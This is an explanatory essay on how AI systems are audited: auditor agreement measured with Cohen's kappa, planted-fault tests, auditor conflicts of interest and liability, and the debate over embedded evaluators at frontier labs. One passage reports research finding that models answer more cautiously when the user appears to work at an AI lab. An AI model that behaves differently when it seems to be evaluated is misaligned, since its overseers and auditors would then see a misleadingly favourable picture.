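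### Giving two auditors the same records

The obvious way to test a standard is to have two auditors apply it independently to the same records. New York unintentionally came close to this when the State Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in published bias audits where the city's department had found one. But both were public bodies checking other people's audits, and the Comptroller's staff knew they were looking for the department's mistakes.

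A proper test at the benefits agency might use 200 restored claim files. Each auditor decides whether the reviewer's check was adequate. Suppose they reach these results:

| | Auditor 2: inadequate | Auditor 2: adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1: inadequate | 8 | 12 |
| Auditor 1: adequate | 12 | 168 |

They agree on 176 of the 200 files, or 88%, which sounds good. But most reviews were adequate in both auditors' eyes, so they would agree often even if each had picked 20 files at random. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then:

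κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Each auditor called 10% of the reviews inadequate, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The auditors agreed on only eight of the 32 reviews that at least one of them found inadequate.

The 24 disputed files are the most useful result of the exercise because they show where the standard needs clearer rules. If the auditors disagreed mainly about reviewers who had opened the payslip for only a few seconds, the standard needs a rule for judging such brief checks. The auditors can then apply the new rule to 200 fresh files. If each auditor again finds 20 inadequate reviews, but both now identify 16 of the same ones, kappa rises to 0.78.

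Both auditors need to see the same files at this stage. If each drew a separate random sample of 59 files and the true failure rate was 2%, there would be a 42% chance that only one of them found a failure, even if both judged every file perfectly. A later test can let them choose their own evidence, to see whether they would think to ask for the printing company's records.

Auditors can agree closely and still miss faults, for example if they all accept a screenshot of the logging settings as evidence. Whoever runs the test should therefore plant known faults and count how many each auditor finds (a seeded-error test). They could, for example, delete 30 entries from a copy of the log and 20 overrides from a copy of the register.

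### Who checks the auditors

Accountants have the most developed system for checking auditors, the AICPA's peer review programme, in which one firm inspects another's past work. The growth of SOC 2 has put the programme under strain. Software vendors now sell platforms that help companies prepare for a SOC 2 examination, and some advertise speed. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, says in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* that "fast and easy" may come at the expense of quality and objectivity.

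One warning sign is a firm that produces identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. Such work doesn't meet professional standards, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. In May 2026 the AICPA told the firms that inspect auditors that a single SOC 2 file often isn't enough to reveal the problem. When inspectors see elevated risk, they may compare several files, often about five, from different partners. In some cases a subject expert then checks the inspectors' conclusions.

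That is a sensible method, and other AI audit schemes could copy it. Its weakness is that firms can choose who inspects them; the AICPA's FAQ on the programme covers what to ask when selecting an inspecting firm (AICPA, 2026). Inspecting firms therefore have the same conflict of interest as auditors chosen by their clients, although the AICPA's extra checks reduce it.

AIUC has a different problem, because it holds several roles at once. It wrote the standard, carries out the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate, while accredited outside firms assess the controls. It also offers insurance for AI agents, according to the audit firm Schellman. Insurance could discourage careless certification, since an insurer that certifies a dangerous agent may have to pay for the damage. But insurers pay only for losses that someone can claim, so they pay nothing when a family is wrongly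 refused a benefit and never learns why. AIUC acknowledges that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

The auditors also need the right skills. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, has introduced an advanced credential in AI auditing that covers AI governance, operations and audit techniques. People who already hold certain audit or accounting qualifications can take it, according to Datacentre Solutions' *ISACA launches 'groundbreaking' advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Certification*. An exam can show that an auditor knows what automation bias is, but credentials have the same limits for auditors as for the agency's reviewers, and planted faults would test both groups better.

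Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would require much more expertise. He told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Few audit firms could staff such a team for a frontier company. But a benefits lawyer, a statistician and someone who can read the database could do most of the work of checking a claim about human review at a benefits agency.

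### Payment, consulting and liability

In most of these arrangements, the organisation under audit chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the next contract. This pressure is worse when there are few clients. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so a firm that specialised in frontier AI and lost one of them could lose a sixth of its market. A regulator could remove much of the pressure by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on the companies, though it would need the competence to choose them well.

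Consulting creates a second conflict, because an auditor who helped design the agency's review process would be assessing their own work. PwC UK (2025) launched an independent assurance service for AI that it describes as complementing, but distinct from, its existing advice on AI risks and controls. A firm can avoid the conflict by providing the two services to different clients. The EU's rules for platform audits are clearer, since they bar anyone who recently consulted for a platform from auditing it.

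In *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune, Desai (2026) argues that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before work begins, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality checks, with accreditation where appropriate.

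Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if companies had to hire accredited firms. Her criticism is still factually correct, because the accord left these standards for the companies to work out later. Requiring accreditation deserves more caution, because it could exclude incompetent auditors but also small research groups that are better at finding faults in models than at documenting their own procedures. Desai concedes that technical evaluators and assurance professionals are both necessary, and that smaller developers need a process they can afford.

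Auditors who can never be sued have little to lose by signing a careless report, while those who could be ruined by one missed failure may decline the work or promise so little that the report is useless. A reasonable compromise would make auditors legally responsible for doing the tests they describe and reporting the results honestly, but not for every later failure. Auditors also need protection from legal threats by the client when they publish an unwelcome finding.

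### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. To let others verify a slowdown, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies. At Anthropic, they would get access comparable to what its own risk teams have, and the right to publish what they found. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material.

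Krywko reports that Chiodo called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive", partly because Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to data, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. The invented case of Model K partly supports this, since one conversation with the tester who objected could have led the auditor to the two missing runs. But an auditor with no documents couldn't have checked the tester's story.

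Embedding evaluators should make such conversations easier, but it also raises the second objection. Chiodo warns that evaluators who have a desk and a badge and go to Friday drinks may come to see the staff as friends and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Both objections are hard to answer at once, because an auditor can't have plenty of access to staff without getting to know them. Splitting the work would help. Embedded evaluators could collect records and conduct interviews for a fixed term, and colleagues who had never met the staff could grade the findings.

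The third dispute is over redaction. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to withhold material has already lost the argument on safety. Amodei answers that Anthropic couldn't redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards remains wary because she expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. The categories for redaction are broad, and almost anything about an unreleased model could count as proprietary.

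The terms of METR's November review offer a partial safeguard. They let METR disclose any redactions and any reliance on redacted material, so readers would at least know that something was missing. A stronger version would let someone with security clearance, independent of both the company and the evaluator, decide disputed redactions.

An evaluator inside the company may also get a misleading view of the model. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that frontier models behave differently on the same tasks depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to work at AI labs. An embedded evaluator using a staff account might therefore see better behaviour than a customer would, so some tests should run from accounts that look like ordinary users'.

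### Fixed checklists and professional judgement

HITRUST, which certifies information security, gives assessors a fixed checklist in its draft assessment manual. For AI logging, it tells them to check, with a sample where possible, that the audited organisation records every input and output, including the exact input and its date and time. For human oversight, they are to confirm that a person can evaluate the AI's outputs and intervene.

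With a checklist of this kind, two auditors should reach the same answer, a small company can afford the audit, and a client can't easily talk the auditor out of a test that everybody has to do. But a company can also pass easily without achieving much. The agency would pass the oversight test if its screen had a working "change" button, even if reviewers had never pressed it. A sample drawn from the log also can't reveal decisions that were never logged.

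Auditors who use judgement can follow the evidence. For example, an auditor who noticed that refusals were missing from the log eight times as often as approvals would drop the plan and investigate refusals. The AICPA's complaint about identical SOC 2 work is that accountants have stopped using judgement. But judgement is hard for outsiders to check, and a grateful or nervous auditor can most easily give the client the benefit of the doubt when relying on it.

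Both approaches are weaker when auditors rely on other people's certificates. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* suggest that auditors examine existing SOC 2, ISO 42001 or similar reports where applicable. That saves time, but if each auditor relies on the one before, the whole chain may rest on a screenshot that nobody has rechecked. An auditor who relies on an earlier report should state which tests it contained and repeat at least one.

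The case for fixed rules is strongest for tests that rely on counting. Every audit of a claim like the agency's could match the log to an outside source in both directions, compare recommendations with outcomes to find unrecorded overrides, and check approval dates against first use. Once the data are available, a competent analyst can make these comparisons in a few days, with little room for honest disagreement about the result. Whether a reviewer properly considered a payslip will remain a matter of judgement. For those findings, auditors could give their reasons in the report and state how often a second auditor, working alone on the same files, agreed.
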